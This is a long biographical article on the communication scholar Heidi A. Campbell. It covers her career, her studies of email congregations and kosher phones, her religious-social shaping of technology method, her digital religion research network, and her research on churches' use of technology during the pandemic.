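# Heidi A. Campbell: her career, her study of digital religion, and her work on AI

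## Education, university posts and field of study

Heidi A. Campbell is a professor of communication at Texas A&M University who studies how religious people and institutions use digital technology. She began in 1997 by studying Christians who met by email, and later turned to websites, mobile phones, video games, internet memes and AI. She focuses mainly on Jewish, Muslim and Christian communities. Georgetown University's Berkley Center credits her with more than 130 articles and books (*Heidi Campbell*).

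Journalists and religious bodies consult Campbell as someone who has watched several technologies enter religious life and compared how different traditions responded. Texas A&M University's profile *Heidi A. Campbell* lists the Houston Chronicle, USA Today, the Guardian, the Wall Street Journal and the BBC World Service among the outlets that have quoted her. Her online CV, which ends around early 2022, also lists talks for the World Council of Churches (April 2020), a US State Department consultation (September 2020) and the Vatican's communication department (May 2021). Such requests increased during the Covid-19 pandemic, when lockdowns pushed congregations that had avoided the internet to hold services online.

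### The field she entered

"Digital religion" means both religious belief and practice as people live it across online and offline settings, and the academic field that studies it. The practice is much older than the term. Campbell (2013) recounts in *The rise of the study of digital religion* that computer hobbyists were already discussing religion on bulletin boards and on Usenet, an early system of discussion groups, in the mid-1980s. In 1992 American Presbyterians founded the First Church of Cyberspace, which held weekly services in a chat forum for more than a decade. Time magazine put the subject on its cover in 1996.

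Scholars began to take notice at about the same time, and many called what they saw "cyber-religion". They never agreed on what the word covered. The sociologist Lorne Dawson reserved it for groups that exist only in cyberspace, while Brenda Brasher, a scholar of religion, applied it to any religious presence online and to new practices inspired by the technology. Campbell objects that "cyber" and "virtual" made the religion they described sound incomplete or fake.

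In 2000 Christopher Helland, another scholar of religion, drew a sharper distinction between "religion online", where the information and rituals come mainly from offline sources, and "online religion", where the practice takes shape on the internet itself. A web page listing the times of Sabbath services is religion online, while a congregation that gathers to worship in a chat room is much closer to online religion. Some cases didn't fit neatly into either category from the start. The website Virtual Jerusalem, for example, let visitors take part remotely, by email and webcam, in the ancient offline ritual of placing prayers in the Western Wall. Helland later revised the scheme to acknowledge that people were blending the two. Campbell still thinks it is useful for working out what a given group is trying to do.

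By 2012 "digital religion" had become the title of conferences in Boulder, Colorado, and Turku, Finland, and of a research project at New York University. Campbell used the term in a 2013 collection of essays to describe the situation in which "online and offline religious spheres have become blended or integrated". By her definition, interactive media change how people worship and whom they listen to, and religious groups bring their own habits and convictions to the media they adopt. A church that streams its Sunday service through a phone app is the kind of example she has in mind, since it does not fit neatly into either the online or the offline category.

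Research methods changed along with the vocabulary. In 2005 Morten Højsgaard and Margit Warburg, who edited an early collection on religion and cyberspace, described the shift as a series of waves. The earliest studies documented what was new about religion online, and ranged from utopian hopes to dire warnings. Researchers then sorted online practices into types, and by the mid-2000s some were using social theory to study how online religion fitted into everyday life. In 2011 Campbell and the Swedish scholar Mia Lövheim added a fourth wave, concerned with how religious life online affects identity, community and authority in the wider culture.

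Campbell wrote much of this history herself. In an essay for *The Digital Religion Yearbook 2021*, she counted 23 books, chapters and articles she had written or co-written that review the field's growth and themes. These reviews cover other scholars' work, but they have given her unusual influence over which names and dates newcomers learn.

### Spring Arbor and Edinburgh

Campbell earned a BA in communications and international studies from Spring Arbor University, Michigan, in 1992. In 1996 she moved to Scotland for a master's degree in theology at the University of Edinburgh, specialising in the theology and ethics of communication, and graduated with distinction in 1997. The move also led her to her field of study. According to The Interfaith Observer's *Heidi Campbell*, she relied on the internet to keep in touch with friends and family across the Atlantic and became fascinated by it.

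She stayed at Edinburgh for a PhD that combined computer-mediated communication with practical theology, the branch of theology concerned with what churches and believers do. She signed the thesis in November 2001 and dates the degree to 2002. Her CV lists the thesis as *Investigating Community Through an Analysis of Christian Email Online Communities*, but the title on the thesis itself begins *An Investigation of the Nature of the Church* and describes its contents better. While still a student, she also wrote for a wider Christian readership. In a 2001 article for the Bible Society, *A New Forum for Religion*, she compared following web links and joining email discussions to going on pilgrimage.

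### The thesis on email congregations

Critics in the late 1990s feared that Christians would stop attending church in person and go online instead. In *An Investigation of the Nature of the Church*, Campbell (2001) asked what online communication offered Christians and how it was changing their dealings with the church offline. She reasoned that email groups already existed, so it was more useful to ask what kind of community they were than whether they could be communities at all. Her working definition combined theological ideas of fellowship with social network analysis, a sociological approach that looks for community in the ties between people instead of in a shared place. She defined a community as a network of relationships between people connected to a common purpose and held together by shared traits and beliefs.

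She chose three email groups that worked in similar ways but differed in theology:

- The Community of Prophecy was a charismatic group whose members wanted to learn about the gift of prophecy.
- The Online Church was an evangelical group for people with sensory impairments, many of them blind.
- The Anglican Communion Online drew together people with ties to the Anglican Church, including a number of clergy.

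Campbell joined each list as a participant and observer, then emailed its members a questionnaire, and later travelled to interview some of them in the United States and Britain. The interviews let her check what she had observed online and learn how members connected the list to the rest of their lives.

Her first conclusion was that the lists supplemented local churches and did not replace them. Of the 38 Anglicans surveyed, 32 were actively involved in their parish and 26 called the list a supplement to it. Members took prayer requests and teaching from the lists to their churches. The Anglicans also made an effort to meet in person, and more than 40 of them attended one gathering in Washington in 1997. When one member became a deacon, eight others travelled to New York for the ceremony, and she slipped away from her own party to email the rest. Members missed physical contact online,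 where they could not hug one another and the Anglicans could not share Communion. The few people who used a list in place of a church mostly regretted it. They had found no church that would accept them or teach what they wanted, or they could not get past bad experiences in an earlier one.

Campbell also found that people joined mainly for relationships, even when information had first attracted them. From this she argued, in the conclusion that explains the thesis's title, that online groups could serve the church as a mirror. When members praised their list for its care and frank conversation, they were often describing what their local church lacked. She identified five things they wanted from any Christian community: relationship, care, a sense of being valued, consistent contact and intimate communication.

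The finding about churchgoing was the most relevant to public worries, but the evidence for it is limited. In the abstract, Campbell states without qualification that online involvement is not causing people to leave their local church; in the final chapter she says "most people", which is safer. Her respondents belonged to three lists that she had selected, and they reported on their own habits. Their answers show that committed list members could also be committed churchgoers. They cannot rule out that others had drifted away, since people who had lost interest in church had less reason to join a Christian list or answer a researcher's questions about it. The conclusions about relationships are better supported because they concern the members' own accounts.

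The published version, *Exploring Religious Community Online: We Are One in the Network*, came out in 2005. It keeps the three groups and takes its subtitle from the thesis's closing chapter. Texas A&M calls it the first comprehensive study of what online communities mean for religious groups. It also seems to have brought Campbell early recognition. According to her CV, a 2006 article in *American Journalism* placed one of her books among the dozen best on the history of media and religion, and this was her only monograph at the time. Its most durable point is the one about prayer requests and train tickets, which showed her subjects living across online and offline settings about a decade before she adopted a term for this.

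### Posts and honours

After her doctorate, Campbell held an 18-month postdoctoral fellowship at Edinburgh's Institute for Advanced Studies in the Humanities in 2003 and 2004. She was also at the University of Haifa in Israel in spring 2004, and returned in the summers of 2006 and 2008. Her research there extended beyond Christianity. In 2006 she won a grant to study how religious beliefs shape Israelis' attitudes to communication technology, and that research contributed to the method she is best known for, the religious-social shaping of technology.

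Texas A&M hired her as an assistant professor of communication in 2005, and she has kept her main post there ever since. She added an affiliation in religious studies in 2010 and became an associate professor in 2011. In 2018 she became a full professor and also held the Harron Family Endowed Chair at Villanova University in Pennsylvania. Villanova described the chair as a "visiting, one-semester appointment" for a senior scholar in its advertisement for the 2016 post, which appears in the Center for Intercultural Dialogue's *Villanova University Harron Chair (Philadelphia)*.

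She received several honours around the time of that promotion. The Religious Communication Association named her Scholar of the Year in 2017. A year later she received an ethics research award for *Networked Theology*, which she wrote with Stephen Garner. The award is named after Clifford Christians, the communication ethicist who had advised her as a doctoral student. From 2020 to 2022 she had $326,000 in funding from the Lilly Endowment, a large American funder of work on religion, to study how churches used technology during the pandemic. None of the earlier outside research grants on her CV exceeds about $30,000.

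In 2018 Campbell became a Presidential Impact Fellow, an honour that Texas A&M created for faculty whose work was gaining national or international notice. The broadcaster KXXV lists her in the second group of fellows in *21 Texas A&M University Scholars named in 2018 Impact Fellows*. Randall (2017), announcing the first group for the university, wrote that each would receive $25,000 a year for three years and keep the title for life. These terms explain most of the difference between her CV, which gives 2018 to 2021, and a short biography that gives "2019–present". The biography is on the project page *When Internet Memes are Mean* at the Center for Advanced Internet Studies, a German research institute where she was a fellow in spring 2020. Its 2019 start date is probably a slip.

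Her position has not changed since the CV ended. Texas A&M University's *2025-26 Faculty Research Fellows* lists her as a professor of communication and journalism and as a fellow that year at the Glasscock Center, the university's humanities institute, which supports books and other projects in progress. She has also won a research impact award from the university's College of Arts and Sciences.

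### "A founder" of digital religion studies

Short biographies of Campbell tend to call her a founder of her field. Texas A&M and the author note that the Portobello Bookshop prints for one of her books both use the phrase "a founder of Digital Religion studies". The Social Science Research Council, in *Heidi A. Campbell*, says slightly more cautiously that she "is considered a founder". The 2021 yearbook introduces her as "one of the founders of this interdisciplinary conversation", but Campbell compiled that volume, and the research network she directs published it. The near-identical wording suggests that a single biography passed from one institution to the next, so these four statements count as one claim. The Berkley Center's profile omits the phrase.

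Campbell did not found the study of digital religion in the sense of being first, as her own histories of the field show. She dates Gregory Price Grieve's writing about neo-pagans online to 1995 and Stephen O'Leary's "Cyberspace as Sacred Space" to 1996, a year before she started her doctorate. Helland's distinction and the first major edited collection, by Jeffrey Hadden and Douglas Cowan, both appeared in 2000. Her thesis reviews existing research on religion and computer-mediated communication and sorts it into four kinds. In *Spiritualising the Internet* (2005), she dates the first international conference on religion and the internet to 2001, in Copenhagen, and traces several later books to it. She describes the term "digital religion" as already emerging when she adopted it.

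The case for her as a founder is better if founding means turning scattered studies into a field that others could recognise and join. Campbell has said that she aimed to justify the subject to sceptical colleagues, map what researchers had found, and make a space where people from different disciplines could work together. In 2005 she argued in *The Information Society*, a journal of internet research, that the discipline was neglecting religion. She calls this the first article on digital religion in an internet studies journal. She and Lövheim edited a special issue of another internet studies journal in 2011. She then built the research network and edited the 2013 textbook. Other scholars treated her as a leading figure during this period, and the organisers of both 2012 conferences on "digital religion", in Boulder and in Turku, invited her to give a keynote.

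It is therefore fair to call Campbell a founder of the field, though not the founder, and more exact to call her one of its main organisers. Lövheim, Helland and Grieve have comparable claims based on their scholarship. Campbell has recently been stepping back from organising. In the 2021 essay she wrote that her years of surveying and defending the field were ending, and she pointed readers to younger colleagues, including Ruth Tsuria, a former student who co-edited the textbook's second edition with her.

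## The method and the main books

Campbell followed her book on email congregations with *When Religion Meets New Media* (2010), a study of Jewish, Muslim and Christian communities that introduced the method she is best known for. She argues that religious communities usually negotiate with a new technology rather than simply accepting or rejecting it. Leaders and members work out which uses they can approve, which they must refuse, and whether the technology could be altered to suit them. She calls this "a complex process of assessment" in the chapter *Considering the Religious-Social Shaping of Technology*.

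### Why she wanted a new method

In her view, much earlier research gave religious people too little credit for making such choices. She borrows a classification from John Ferré, another scholar of religion and media. Ferré wrote that some religious groups treat a medium as a conduit, a neutral channel for any message. Evangelicals who used television and the internet to spread the gospel usually thought this way. Other groups treat a medium as a "mode of knowing" with values of its own. In their view, a church that goes on television risks adopting its emphasis on entertainment.

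Campbell found both attitudes among scholars too. Those who thought of media as a conduit catalogued what believers did and rarely asked why. Others thought that media impose their own values, and they saw few choices for believers besides giving in or resisting. She counts the communication ethicist Clifford Christians among the scholars who left too little room for creative adaptation. She preferred to treat media as a social institution, which people make and can therefore remake.

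To study this, she turned to the "social shaping of technology", an approach in sociology that explains how a device develops by the choices of the people who design and use it. Her main precedent is Diane Zimmerman-Umble's research on the Amish. In 1909 Amish leaders in Pennsylvania barred telephones from most homes because they thought having one in the house encouraged gossip, individualism and contact with outsiders. Families still shared telephones in booths, often where several farms met, and the Amish later allowed telephones in workshops and small businesses.

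Campbell thought that religious communities needed a version of this approach to themselves, since they also have sacred texts, traditions of interpretation and leaders with the standing to rule on a technology. She called her version the religious-social shaping of technology, or RSST. A researcher who uses it works through four steps:

1. History and tradition. The researcher finds out how the community dealt with earlier media, starting with its scriptures. Old decisions about who may interpret a sacred text often set the pattern for later rulings.
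2. Core beliefs and patterns. A community has to apply its inherited values to present conditions, so the researcher looks at what it cares about now and which uses of media it encourages or discourages.
3. Negotiation. Leaders and members compare the new technology with older ones to see whether existing rules will do. If the technology is both useful and troubling, they may try to change it. The researcher also establishes who has the right to decide.
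4. Communal framing and discourse. The researcher studies how the community talks about the technology afterwards: how it justifies the use, marks the limits and reaffirms its traditions. Campbell notes that earlier social-shaping studies seldom did this.

### The kosher cell phone

The book's main worked example is the kosher cell phone, which rabbis certify as fit for ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Jews. Other scholars and reporters have since studied it, and their accounts add detail to each step.

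Haredi rabbis had earlier banned television and secular newspapers, with more success than they later had in banning the internet, according to Religion News Service. They first forbade the internet completely, then allowed filtered access on home computers because people needed it for daily life and work. Women had a large part in this change. In many Haredi families the wife earns the living while the husband studies Torah. Karine Barzilai-Nahon and Gad Barzilai, in a study that Campbell draws on, found that women defended the internet as a necessity that let them work from home.

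The values at stake were modesty, separation from secular culture and respect for rabbinic authority. Kiron (2017), in a review of Campbell's collection *Digital Judaism*, recounts that protests broke out in Israel only once phones offered easy access to the internet, in 2005. In The World's *Orthodox Jews in United Kingdom offer 'kosher' certified cell phones* (2012), Rabbi Chanoch Kesselman said rabbinic authorities in Britain were also very concerned about young people texting, because they had decided that it wasted time and encouraged immodest exchanges that would not happen face to face. Rosenberg, Blondheim and Katz (2019), in *It's the text, stupid!*, identified a further motive in Israel, where silent messages made it harder for the community to monitor its members.

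The negotiation was between rabbis and phone companies. A rabbinical committee for communications demanded an acceptable phone, and an Israeli firm, Mirs, agreed to supply one. Its competitors followed when they saw the size of the market. The Forward's *Kosher Tech* describes the approved phone as having no internet, camera or text messages. Israeli versions also blocked erotic and gambling services. The phones had recognisable number sequences, so anyone could tell from a number whether its owner was using an approved device.

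The phone's defenders compared it to food. Kesselman said that using a phone with the seal was "similar to buying any article that is certified as kosher", which made a new device sound like an ordinary purchase for an observant household. In Israel, Haredi campaigners put up wall posters against the new phones. Hananel Rosenberg and Tsuriel Rashi examined about a hundred of them. Rabbis connected with the committee had signed some, stricter rabbis outside it had signed others, and many were anonymous. Outside a British synagogue, Menachem Weinstein told The World that ultra-Orthodox Jews disagreed about whether they needed the phone.

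The example suits the method very well, perhaps too well, because the rabbis could promise the companies a large block of loyal customers, which few religious leaders can do. "Negotiation" also sounds gentler than what followed. *Do mobile phone numbers have politics?* (Ashuri, Shacham and Vidmann) describes how Haredi leaders used phone numbers to identify members with unauthorised phones, and *The smartphone and its punishment* (Rosenberg and Blondheim) documents severe sanctions against smartphone users. The settlement also kept changing. When modified smartphones with rabbinic approval appeared, the researcher Amiram Golan argued in The Forward's *Kosher Smart Phone Arrives* that the Haredi public had forced the rabbis to accept them by not fully observing the ban. *Haredi Society and the Internet* (Black, 2022) reports that most Haredi groups united in protest when Israel's communications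 minister planned to abolish the special number prefixes.

Campbell still uses the phone as an example when she explains RSST. In Anagoge Podcast's *God and Technology with Heidi Campbell*, recorded after some 30 years of research, she cites it and Communion over Zoom as evidence that even very conservative groups filter technology through their values rather than refuse it outright.

### Networked religion

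RSST starts with a community that has boundaries and leaders. Two years later Campbell described people whose ties to any one community were looser. Campbell (2012), in *Understanding the Relationship between Religion Online and Offline in a Networked Society*, gave the name "networked religion" to five traits that she found in research on religious practice online:

- Networked community means that people belong to several loose groups, with different degrees of commitment, instead of one close congregation. The Anglican cathedral in the virtual world Second Life drew more than 400 people to its weekly services and had official links with the Anglican Communion offline.
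- Storied identity means that people assemble a religious self from many sources and try to make it into a coherent story. Religious bloggers do this when they write about their spiritual journeys and choose which authorities and traditions to link to.
- Shifting authority means that online figures gain influence while established leaders try to keep or recover theirs. In 2010 some Israeli rabbis banned Haredi websites, including the forum Bhadrei Haredim, whose webmasters had become unofficial religious leaders.
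- Convergent practice means that people blend rituals and ideas from different places, religious and secular. After Michael Jackson died in 2009, fans built online shrines that combined traditional mourning with their own ideas of the afterlife.
- Multisite reality means that online and offline life run into each other, and that people bring offline beliefs with them when they go online. Evangelicals who organised an Internet Evangelism Day were using the web for a mission they already had.

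Campbell mainly argues that the internet did not create these traits. Sociologists had also found people drifting from institutions and mixing traditions offline, so she treats online religion as a small-scale model of changes in Western religion generally. She told Faith & Leadership, an online magazine for Christian leaders, that believers do not travel between a church world and an internet world but "just live in both spaces."

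The five traits are a useful checklist, but Campbell derived them from other people's studies. She read three well-known essay collections and several special journal issues, and found that scholars kept returning to community, identity, authority, ritual and the relation between online and offline religion. She turned each topic into a trait, so the list may reflect what interested researchers in the 2000s as much as what believers were doing. She also concedes that some of what it describes is old, since people have always combined official religion with practices of their own.

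Campbell and the communication scholar Wendi Bellar later expanded the scheme in *Digital Religion: The Basics*, a short introduction for students. They kept the five traits and added a sixth, "experiential authenticity", which concerns how people decide that an online religious experience is real. Critics of online worship had raised this question from the beginning.

### Religious digital creatives

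The webmasters who worried the Israeli rabbis belong to a group that Campbell later studied in its own right. In *Digital Creatives and the Rethinking of Religious Authority* (2020), she calls them "religious digital creatives", people whose digital work serves a religious purpose. In Boetcher's interview with her, *Religious Digital Creatives and Artificial Intelligence*, she divides them by their relation to religious institutions.

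Digital entrepreneurs often come from the technology industry and have a strong commitment to a faith, but they work outside its organisations, for example by building a prayer app independently. Priests and pastors often misunderstand them or see them as competitors. Digital spokespersons are hired by a religious organisation to run its website, app or social media. Many come from journalism or older media and learn the digital side on the job. Digital strategists already have a religious role, such as nun, pastor or teacher, and use digital media to do it better.

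Campbell finds that digital work gives people religious influence whether or not anyone has granted them authority. The clearest examples are the spokespersons, whose employers tend to think of them as the people who "just do our website". But people who encounter the organisation online see the website as the organisation itself, so whoever chooses its words and pictures speaks for the faith without holding a title. Established leaders can gain influence too, since a pastor who is good at social media may reach far more people than before.

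Campbell describes the book as a decade-long comparative study of digital creatives around the world. While she was collecting material, she told Faith & Leadership that she had been interviewing web designers and denominational media officers. Many wanted to experiment but lacked money or time, or had superiors who wondered why they weren't working on the newsletter. Such interviews are good evidence of how creatives see their position and how officials treat them. It is harder to establish whether believers defer to a webmaster on religious questions, because that depends on what the believers themselves say and do.

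### Textbooks, theology and edited collections

Campbell has also edited several of the books that introduce students to the field. The best known is *Digital Religion* (2013), which combines essays on themes such as ritual, identity, community and authority with case studies, including one on the kosher phone. The second edition (2021), edited with Ruth Tsuria, gives more attention to mobile and social media and to embodiment, the part the body plays in worship. *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Religion*, which Campbell edited with the communication scholar Pauline Hope Cheong, is a larger reference work for researchers.

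Campbell also edited collections on particular subjects. She and Gregory Grieve edited *Playing with Religion in Digital Games* (2014), and in *Digital Judaism* (2015) contributors applied her approach to several kinds of Jewish communities. Aya Yadlin-Segal, for example, used RSST to study an Israeli Facebook page of religious jokes, and interviewed members about how the page fitted their offline values. Kiron called the collection "path-breaking" and thought the case studies illustrated the method vividly.

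Campbell and Garner wrote *Networked Theology* (2016) for Christians who want to decide how to use digital media. They introduce the theology of technology and new media theory, then ask who counts as a neighbour in digital culture and how a faith community should respond. Their answer includes people one never meets in person, and they connect this broad view of neighbours to the Christian belief that God became human in Jesus. In a review of the book, Annalee Ward wondered how that belief comes across "when embodied presence is not central" to religious practice.

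### RSST and mediatization theory

The main rival to RSST is mediatization theory, whose supporters hold that media reshape religion by a logic of their own. Its leading advocates in the study of religion are the Scandinavian scholars Stig Hjarvard and Knut Lundby. They argue that religion declines as media spread, because modern media have taken over much of what churches used to do and spread what Hjarvard calls "banal" religious elements, such as belief in magic, in place of church doctrine.

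A researcher using RSST picks a community and asks what it did with a technology, while a mediatization theorist looks at a whole society and asks what media did to its religion. The kosher phone offers some support for both approaches. Rabbis persuaded companies to remove functions that most customers wanted, which is hard to explain if media simply impose their logic. But the rabbis also needed a committee, special phone numbers and eventually punishments to control a device they had never asked for. A mediatization theorist could fairly argue that the phone had changed how the community governed itself.

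Rota and Krüger (2019), in *The Dynamics of Religion, Media, and Community*, take a position closer to Campbell's. They object that Hjarvard and Lundby neglect religious groups as producers of media and rely on a nostalgic picture of a pure religion that modern media spoiled. They call RSST extremely useful and the most influential concept in research on what religious people do with media, but they also think it has three weaknesses.

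The first criticism is that Campbell concentrates on institutions. Her model works for the Amish or for Haredi Jews, whose leaders can supervise members closely, but in many communities people already use new media at work and at home before any religious authority has taken a position. Even when leaders give guidance, members may not follow it. This is the most serious of the three criticisms, and it is supported by the later history of the kosher phone and by Campbell's own account of networked religion, which describes people who belong to several groups and don't take orders from any of them.

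Rota and Krüger also say that RSST makes adaptation look like a single event, after which a technology is either accepted or rejected. Their counterexample is the Jehovah's Witnesses, who embraced radio in the early 1920s as a heavenly tool for mission. They gave it up after conflicts with broadcasters and began playing recorded sermons on doorsteps with portable gramophones. Later they warned their members about the internet for almost two decades before launching an ambitious website in 2012. The criticism is only partly fair to Campbell, who describes the Amish relaxing their telephone rules over time. Still, her four steps end with a justification, and the list includes no instruction to repeat the process.

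Their remaining complaint is that Campbell treats media mainly as a moral problem for audiences, and so overlooks religious groups that make their own media. Her book on digital creatives, published the following year, largely addresses this complaint because everyone in it produces media.

Quentin Schultze, a communication scholar at Calvin College, raised a different doubt when he reviewed *When Religion Meets New Media* for Christian Scholar's Review. He welcomed Campbell's rejection of the stereotype that devout people are against technology, but was not convinced that religious groups are really "meaning-makers", as she puts it. He thought her own cases suggested that they apply very old language and beliefs to new situations. Campbell had criticised his earlier work for treating technology as something to distrust, so he was not a neutral reader. But his point has some force, because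 calling a phone kosher extends an old category to a new object, and it persuades people because the category is old. Campbell can accept most of this, since her first step is to study a community's tradition. They differ mainly over how much a community changes its tradition when applying it to something new.

Neither of these critiques covers the platforms on which religious life now takes place, or the algorithms that determine which religious posts people see. The Social Science Research Council's *From Online Rituals to Digital Afterlife* describes researchers' growing interest in both since then. Mirs changed its phone because a committee of rabbis could offer it customers. A congregation that depends on Instagram or TikTok has nobody comparable to bargain with, and its members can do little to change the product beyond choosing how to use it.

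## The research network, its publications and her editorial work

Campbell did much of her organising through the Network for New Media, Religion and Digital Culture Studies (the Network), an online research hub at Texas A&M that she founded and directs. According to Chaffee's (2014) profile of her in The Interfaith Observer, she began by gathering websites, blogs and publications from scholars around the world to help make her case for the subject. She and her students first put the material on a wiki, which became a blog and then the Network.

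### How the Network works

The website's two main parts are a scholars index and a research database. In the index, members post profiles tagged with their expertise, so that a student can find others who work on a topic. In the database, they share publications, and Campbell told Boetcher that she had posted her entire research library there. By 2014 the bibliography had more than 500 entries, and Campbell had also collected over 400 religious apps for researchers to study. The site also carries news, job advertisements, conference notices and short articles about current research.

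Applicants fill in a form and email a short biography with their reasons for joining. Once accepted, they can write to other members, add to the bibliography and contribute news.

The Network's membership grew quickly. Annenberg Library's *Network for New Media, Religion and Digital Culture Studies* (2014) put it at around 200 in September 2014, and Chaffee reported 250 a month later. Campbell reported more than 800 members around 2020, the latest public figure. That figure counts people who have signed up, many of whom may do little more than read. The librarian who reviewed the site for Annenberg Library liked it but noted that, although the news section seemed designed for contributions from all members, "the same few folks" were posting.

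### When it began

Accounts date the Network's founding anywhere from 2009 to 2011, partly because they refer to different steps. Campbell's CV lists a $10,000 fellowship in 2009 from the Glasscock Center for a "New Media, Religion and Digital Culture Project" and dates her directorship from the same year. In a blog post of 7 February 2012, *Announcing the Launch of the New Media, Religion & Digital Culture Studies*, she dated the Network to 2010 and announced that its website had opened. Texas A&M University's *Network for New Media, Religion and Digital Culture Studies* (2024) also gives 2010, and credits the university's digital humanities initiative with helping complete the project. But Campbell told Boetcher that the Network started in 2011 and launched its website in 2012.

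The best date for the network's founding is 2010. Campbell gave that date within two years of the founding and repeated it in the 2021 yearbook. The date 2011 comes from one interview about a decade later. The funding came a year before the founding, and the public website followed in early 2012.

### Digital Religion Publications

The Network has its own imprint, Digital Religion Publications (also listed in Campbell's CV as Digital Religion Publishing), which releases eBooks through the Texas A&M library's repository. The imprint was most useful to her in 2020, when churches had to move their services online in March and wanted advice immediately. It later published her *Thinking Tools on AI, Religion and Culture*.

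Campbell published *The Distanced Church* the following month. It gathered thirty researchers and pastors to reflect on what they were doing and what churches should consider, according to the *Overview Report of Key Findings From The Distanced Church*. She gave a webinar on its lessons on 15 April. An academic press normally needs many months to produce a collection of that size.

She released three more eBooks that year:

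- *Religion in Quarantine* looked ahead to religion after the pandemic. It won an outstanding edited book award from a division of the National Communication Association, an American scholarly society.
- *Digital Ecclesiology* took up the theological questions that the first book had raised. Ecclesiology is the branch of theology concerned with what a church is, and Campbell, in *Digital Ecclesiology*, asked how embracing digital media affects the answer.
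- *Social Distancing in a World of Memes* came from a project with a $500 university grant. In a related article, Campbell and Zachary Sheldon, one of her doctoral students, found that memes about American Christianity generally presented social distancing favourably. The memes criticised believers who seemed to put church customs ahead of the faith's core values.

Two follow-ups appeared in 2021. For *Revisiting the Distanced Church*, Campbell asked key contributors to the first book how their views had changed after a year. She and Troy Shepherd also condensed three of the 2020 books into ten lessons for religious leaders, under the title *What Should Post-Pandemic Religion Look Like?*

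These books are most valuable as a record of what pastors and scholars thought at the time. *The Distanced Church* in particular could report little about the results of online services, because its contributors had been holding them for only a few weeks. Its contributors were also people willing to write about the experience, and many of the pastors among them described the pandemic as an opportunity. Campbell's next study reached far more churches, including many that were struggling.

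### The study of churches during the pandemic

Campbell's Lilly Endowment grant paid for Tech in Churches During COVID-19, a study of about 2,700 Indiana congregations. All had received grants from the Center for Congregations, an Indianapolis organisation, to buy technology for online worship. Applicants could request up to $5,000.

For the first report, published in November 2021, Campbell's team analysed 50 online discussions in which 478 church leaders talked about their technical problems. For the second, *Mission to Serve Tech* (2023), Campbell, Daly and colleagues coded the churches' 2020 grant applications and compared them with the final reports the churches submitted in 2021. A third report used a survey of grant recipients to see what had lasted.

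Most of the churches were small. In the 2,341 cases with attendance figures, about four in ten drew no more than 80 people a week before the pandemic, and more than eight in ten drew no more than 300. About two-thirds of the congregations were predominantly white and English-speaking, 22.5% were multicultural and 9.3% were African American.

Many churches lacked basic equipment. Cameras and video equipment were the main purchase for 82% of churches, and over half of the requests for cameras came from churches that had never owned one. In nearly 85% of cases the aim was to stream services live. Nobody at one small Baptist church had run a camera before, but the church expected to learn how if it got the grant. An African American gospel church also planned to stream its services but found its new website more useful, because members could keep in touch all week instead of for an hour on Sunday.

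#### Pastors' technical background

Campbell's team reported in Faith & Leadership that nearly two-thirds of pastors felt less prepared for technology than for any other new duty they took on because of the pandemic. One pastor discovered just before recording a first online service that the church had no tripod, and taped an iPhone to a ladder instead. The Pluralism Project's *When Churches Closed, Religious Leaders Turned To Tech* describes an Episcopal priest in Indianapolis who was exhausted and felt that her online services fell flat.

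In *Needed but Lacking*, a short paper based on the group discussions, Campbell argued that pastors should learn to use basic media equipment, understand how the internet works and affects churches, and solve technical problems as they come up. The team also found that pastors who were open to changing how they worshipped experienced less stress. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that their attitude reduced the stress, because a pastor with a good internet connection and a capable volunteer would find it easier to be open-minded.

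#### Unequal access

During the pandemic, many churches first encountered the digital divide, the gap between people with and without access to technology. Small and rural congregations suffered most, since even with a new camera they could not stream video without an adequate internet connection. The *Report 2 Executive Summary of Mission to Serve Tech* (2023) puts around 70% of recipients in "small, rural towns or cities", which makes the sample sound more rural than it was. In the full report, just under 20% of churches described their setting as rural, and the total approaches 70% only when small towns and small cities are included.

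Campbell found that money and equipment explained only part of the problem. In *When Churches Discovered the Digital Divide* (2023), she also discusses what she calls digital reluctance, an unwillingness to adopt technology because of fear or unfamiliarity. About 80% of the churches said they had previously ignored technology and social media or refused to use them. A few reluctant people could keep a whole congregation offline (Thriving Congregations, *Technological hesitancy and digital reluctance can be barriers to digital justice*). In some churches, younger members who wanted to experiment clashed with older ones, and some leaders thought this was one reason younger people were slower to return to the building.

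The concept of digital reluctance does not fit easily with RSST, which treats believers' decisions about media as reasoned choices. In the church study, Campbell's team described congregations' resistance as "self-imposed limitations". One pastor told them that some members saw online worship as "giving up on the core of their faith". That is a religious objection, and a researcher using RSST would have to trace it to the church's history and beliefs before attributing it to fear.

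#### How far the findings reach

The study is especially valuable because it covers hundreds of small churches, which rarely have the time or staff to document what they do. But every church in it had applied for money to buy technology, so it cannot represent congregations that refused to go online or had all the equipment they needed. Churches also had reason to stress how badly they needed help when they applied, and to tell the Center that its money had done good if they received it. The Lilly Endowment funded both the grants and the research.

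The figures on equipment are the most reliable, because they record what churches asked for and bought. The team had to interpret much vaguer statements to classify each church's mission, and their account is not entirely consistent. They write once that the largest group of pastors put serving outsiders first, but in their results the largest group, at 31.3%, put services to members first.

The third report, *We're Still Here*, suggests that the change lasted. Campbell told Faith & Leadership that most of the churches surveyed still combined online and in-person ministry in some form. Many small churches were short of volunteers and money for this, but feared they might not survive without some online presence.

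### Editorial roles

Campbell's CV gives the following editorial posts. "Onwards" means that she still held the post when the CV ended in early 2022.

| Publication | Role | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Routledge Studies in Religion and Digital Culture | Lead editor of the book series | 2013 onwards |
| Journal of Religion, Media and Digital Culture | Managing editor | 2018–2021 |
| | Board member | 2012–2018, 2021 onwards |
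| Human Behavior and Emerging Technologies | Associate editor | 2021 onwards |
| | Board member | 2018 onwards |
| Reading Religion | Associate editor | 2021 onwards |
| New Media and Society | Board member | 2012 onwards |
| Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication | Board member | 2013 onwards |
| Ecclesial Practices | Board member | 2013 onwards |
| Church, Communication & Culture | Board member | 2016 onwards |
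| International Journal of Internet Research Ethics | Board member | 2007–2016 |
| Journal of Technology, Theology and Religion | Board member | 2010–2012 |

The Routledge post is probably current, since Texas A&M University's profile still listed her as a co-editor of the series in February 2026. The same profile lists her as co-editor of the Journal of Religion, Media and Digital Culture, but this seems out of date, because according to her CV she left the managing editor's post in 2021 and returned to the board. It is uncertain whether she still holds the other posts.

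Her role at T&T Clark, an academic theology publisher, is also unclear. T&T Clark is due to publish *(Dis)Connected*, a book about digital theology in different parts of the world, on 24 December 2026. One bookseller lists the book under Campbell, Mannerfelt and Höhne, while another names only Mannerfelt and Höhne as editors. Campbell could be a third editor or the editor of a series that includes the book, but neither listing mentions a series.

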